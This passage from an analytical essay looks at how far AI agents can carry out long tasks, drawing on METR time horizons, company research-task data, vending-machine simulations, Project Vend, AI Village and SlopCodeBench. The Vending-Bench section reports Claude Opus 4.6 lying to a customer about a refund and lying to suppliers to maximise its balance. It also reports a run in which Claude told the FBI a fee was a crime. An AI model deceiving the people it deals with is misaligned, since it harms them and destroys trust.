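4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

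METR doesn't count a job as long if several people could easily divide it up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated program, where fixing one fault exposes another and the agent needs to remember what it has already tried. These tasks therefore involve serial experience, but only as much as fits into one job.

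| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR (2026) published the first four values in January. In March, it corrected an error that had inflated some recent values by up to 20%, which is small compared with the intervals. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long those tasks would take people.

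By May, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November, adding much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled about every seven months. In January, Cotra had guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

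The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and most of the human times in the new set are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon reported as 40 hours could then really be 17 hours or 92 hours.

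A tenfold increase in the time horizon is also harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI models have about as much difficulty with a 30-minute task as with a 2-minute one, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the recent gains more impressive than the earlier ones.

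For the third position, the main weakness of these tasks is that they are self-contained. The instructions are clear, a program can usually score the result, and the agent needs no knowledge of earlier conversations or decisions. METR compares the agents to a new employee or a freelancer, rather than to someone who has worked on the project for a year. Later consequences of the agent's work don't affect its score, and it has no client's trust to lose.

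### The gap between 50% and 80% success

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that METR first measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. The table gives a higher 50% figure because METR later changed its tasks. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours.

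A curve of the kind METR uses has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply that β is about 0.8. If the curve held for very short tasks as well, GPT-5 would have a 95% horizon of about 4 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

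For many tasks, GPT-5's success evidently depended more on what the work involved than on how long it took. If the model had been equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes instead of 25. But tasks of the same length were not equally hard for it. Among those that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

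### How small errors limit long tasks

A task with many steps requires very high accuracy at each one. If every step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The number of steps an agent can complete with overall success rate s is therefore

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
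| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to notice in a test of single steps, but it makes the longest task the agent can complete ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha and colleagues, argues that slow progress on short tests can therefore hide fast progress on long tasks. This supports the third position, because a developer can raise accuracy on single steps with short episodes.

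But steps in real work are not independent. Agents can notice and correct some mistakes, which lets them go further than the table suggests. Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model had to look up the numbers for certain words and add them to a running total. Some small models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy fell as the task went on. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns.

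The researchers then altered the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make a mistake at the same point in the task. They call this effect self-conditioning, and it persisted in larger models.

If an agent had a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, and a 5% chance at each step afterwards, it would make about 2.5 mistakes on average over 100 steps, compared with 1 if the chance had stayed at 1%.

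Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, and Claude Sonnet 4 could carry out 432. Leading models now normally reason before they answer, so this weakness has probably shrunk. Still, a wrong total affects only later totals, while an agent that misunderstands a client in the first week leaves behind emails, files and promises based on the misunderstanding. Those remain even if the agent reasons carefully in the second week.

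### Real research tasks at AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how their agents do on work that their own staff give them. These tasks are less tidy than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
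| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, as supporters of the third position would expect. The drop from shorter to longer tasks is also smaller than it would be if errors were independent. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, so the October rate would fall from 46% on the shorter tasks to 21% on the longer ones, but it fell only to 35%.

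Success again varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, but only 25% of jobs writing software to run models for users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that the agents still struggle to plan experiments and judge research, and often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

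OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. The real progress was greater than the table shows if they began to delegate harder work, and smaller if they learned to avoid jobs that agents do badly. OpenAI had said in September that it now had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These success rates fit that claim only if an agent counts as able to do such tasks even when it often fails at them.

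In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Using data from Google and OpenAI, he estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend and a general index of AI capability are roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times his figures.

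Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. METR times people who are new to the task, while someone who already knows the project might do it up to ten times as fast. A task that METR rates at three hours could therefore take an OpenAI researcher 18 minutes. That would still leave a gap of three or four times, so Naam is probably right that messy work is harder for agents than METR's tasks of the same length. His figures are weaker evidence about long work itself, because an agent can miss an 80% target on short tasks by being bad at one common type.

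METR's November update also included some less tidy tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged whether they would be useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal did see some progress in designing evaluations, since Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" and every model from a year earlier was clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so the rate of improvement is hard to predict.

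### Running a shop

Running a business combines many of the things METR's tasks leave out. Stock ordered today sells next week, a supplier can turn out to be dishonest, and a discount for one customer leads others to ask for the same.

In 2025, the AI safety company Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Each run uses more than 20 million tokens, far more than fits in a context window, so the agent has to keep notes.

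In the original version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 in cash and inventory at the end of five runs, while the one person who tried the task made $844. But in its worst run, Claude sold nothing. Every model had runs that failed, often because the model misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These failures did not tend to happen when the context window filled up, which suggests that lack of memory was not the main cause.

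A second version lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Newer models handled its length much better. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 three months later. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn around $63,000, about eight times the better result.

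Opus 4.6 earned some of its money dishonestly. It told a customer that a refund was on its way and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers about how much business it would give them. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after one year, so a bad reputation after that date would not affect its result. The simulation is therefore a much better test of whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal for a year than of whether it can keep anyone's trust.

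Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same kind of work with real customers in Project Vend. For about a month in early 2025, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The agent found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. Employees talked it into many discounts. When one employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, the agent announced a plan to end the employee discount, but it brought the discount back within days.

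In the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and gave the agent better records of its customers, stock and costs. It also added a second agent as chief executive. Weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic thought making the agent follow fixed procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a customer, helped more than the chief executive did. Because the company changed the model and the tools together, nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement.

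The agent remained easy to mislead. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions months later at a fixed price, and both agents supported it until somebody told them that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. A human shopkeeper might not have known the law either, but would probably have questioned whether an office shop needed that many onions.

### Agents working together for weeks

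In the AI Village, a public project by the nonprofit Sage, several agents share a group chat and each has its own computer. They work towards a common goal for a few hours on most days. Their first goal, in April 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. Four agents raised about $2,000 in 30 days. They later organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended.

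These were real projects that lasted for weeks, and their results depended on people outside them. But the agents wasted much of their time on problems with ordinary websites, and on information that one of them had made up and the others believed. For example, they spent hours looking for a list of contacts that never existed. Viewers could also give them advice during the first project, so the money raised partly reflects human help.

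These models are all at least several generations old, and the Village has no fixed score for comparing them fairly with later ones. It is more useful for studying the ways long projects go wrong than for measuring how quickly agents are improving.

### Extending the same program

Orlanski and colleagues (2026) designed *SlopCodeBench* to test whether agents can handle the consequences of their own earlier decisions. It has 20 programming problems, split into 93 stages in total. At each stage, the agent receives new requirements and must extend its earlier code.

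None of the 11 models tested completed a problem from start to finish. The best one passed 17.2% of the stages. In 80% of the runs, the program's complexity became more concentrated in a few large, tangled functions, and in about 90% the code became more repetitive or padded. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version, but the quality still declined in later stages.

The models date from early 2026 or before, and later ones may do much better. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from training on short episodes. If an episode ends when the current tests pass, an agent earns no reward for making the code easy to change later. An episode that continued through five rounds of changes would reward this, and it might still take only a few hours, because new requirements can arrive as soon as the agent finishes the old ones.

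### Knowledge, memory and judgement

Some failures on long tasks come from not knowing how to do something, some from losing track of what has happened, and others from choosing badly despite having the relevant facts.

| Kind of failure | Example | Progress with newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The agent can't find a fault in an unfamiliar program | Very large on tasks that a program can check |
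| Memory | The agent forgets an order or thinks it has already arrived | Substantial, helped by better records |
| Judgement | The agent gives a discount to everyone who asks | Some, but still well below people on the tests available |

METR's time horizons are strong evidence for the first row, since they rose from minutes to days in about three years. The evidence on memory is weaker because the newer models in Vending-Bench and Project Vend also ran in a different simulation or had better tools.

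Judgement is the hardest of the three to measure, and the categories overlap. An agent that sells a metal cube at a loss may have forgotten the price it paid or given in to a customer. Anthropic's fixed procedures show that better organisation can make up for some poor judgement. An agent that has to look up the cost before quoting a price needs less commercial sense to avoid a loss.

People acquire much of this judgement by seeing how their earlier choices turned out. A METR researcher can remember evaluations that looked clever but measured nothing useful. Training on tasks with immediate answers provides few such lessons, which may explain why models have improved least here. Judgement is also hard to train because no program can reliably grade the design of an evaluation, even one that takes only an hour to design, and longer episodes would not solve that problem.

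### How long are the training episodes?

Better results on long tasks support the third position only if the models learned from much shorter tasks. The leading AI companies don't publish how long their training episodes are. If GPT-6 Astra can do a week's work after training only on tasks that take a person an hour, it can handle tasks about forty times longer than those it trained on, far beyond the factor of about two that DeepMind's AdA achieved. If its training included many week-long tasks, its success on them doesn't show that it can extend what it learned from short tasks to long ones.

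The second explanation is quite plausible, since Barber and Denain's interviewees reported growing demand for longer tasks. An agent might also need less than a week for a task that takes a person a week. If it works five times as fast as a person, it could finish a 40-hour task in 8 hours, so a developer could run thousands of such tasks in parallel overnight.

Outside evaluators have not been able to supply the missing details. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. Companies have the same reason not to disclose how they train agents for long tasks.

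A company could settle the question by training two copies of the same model with equal computing power, one on tasks of up to an hour and the other on tasks of up to a week, and then testing both on month-long projects. The projects would have to resemble real ones, including the waits for customers, suppliers and colleagues to respond.
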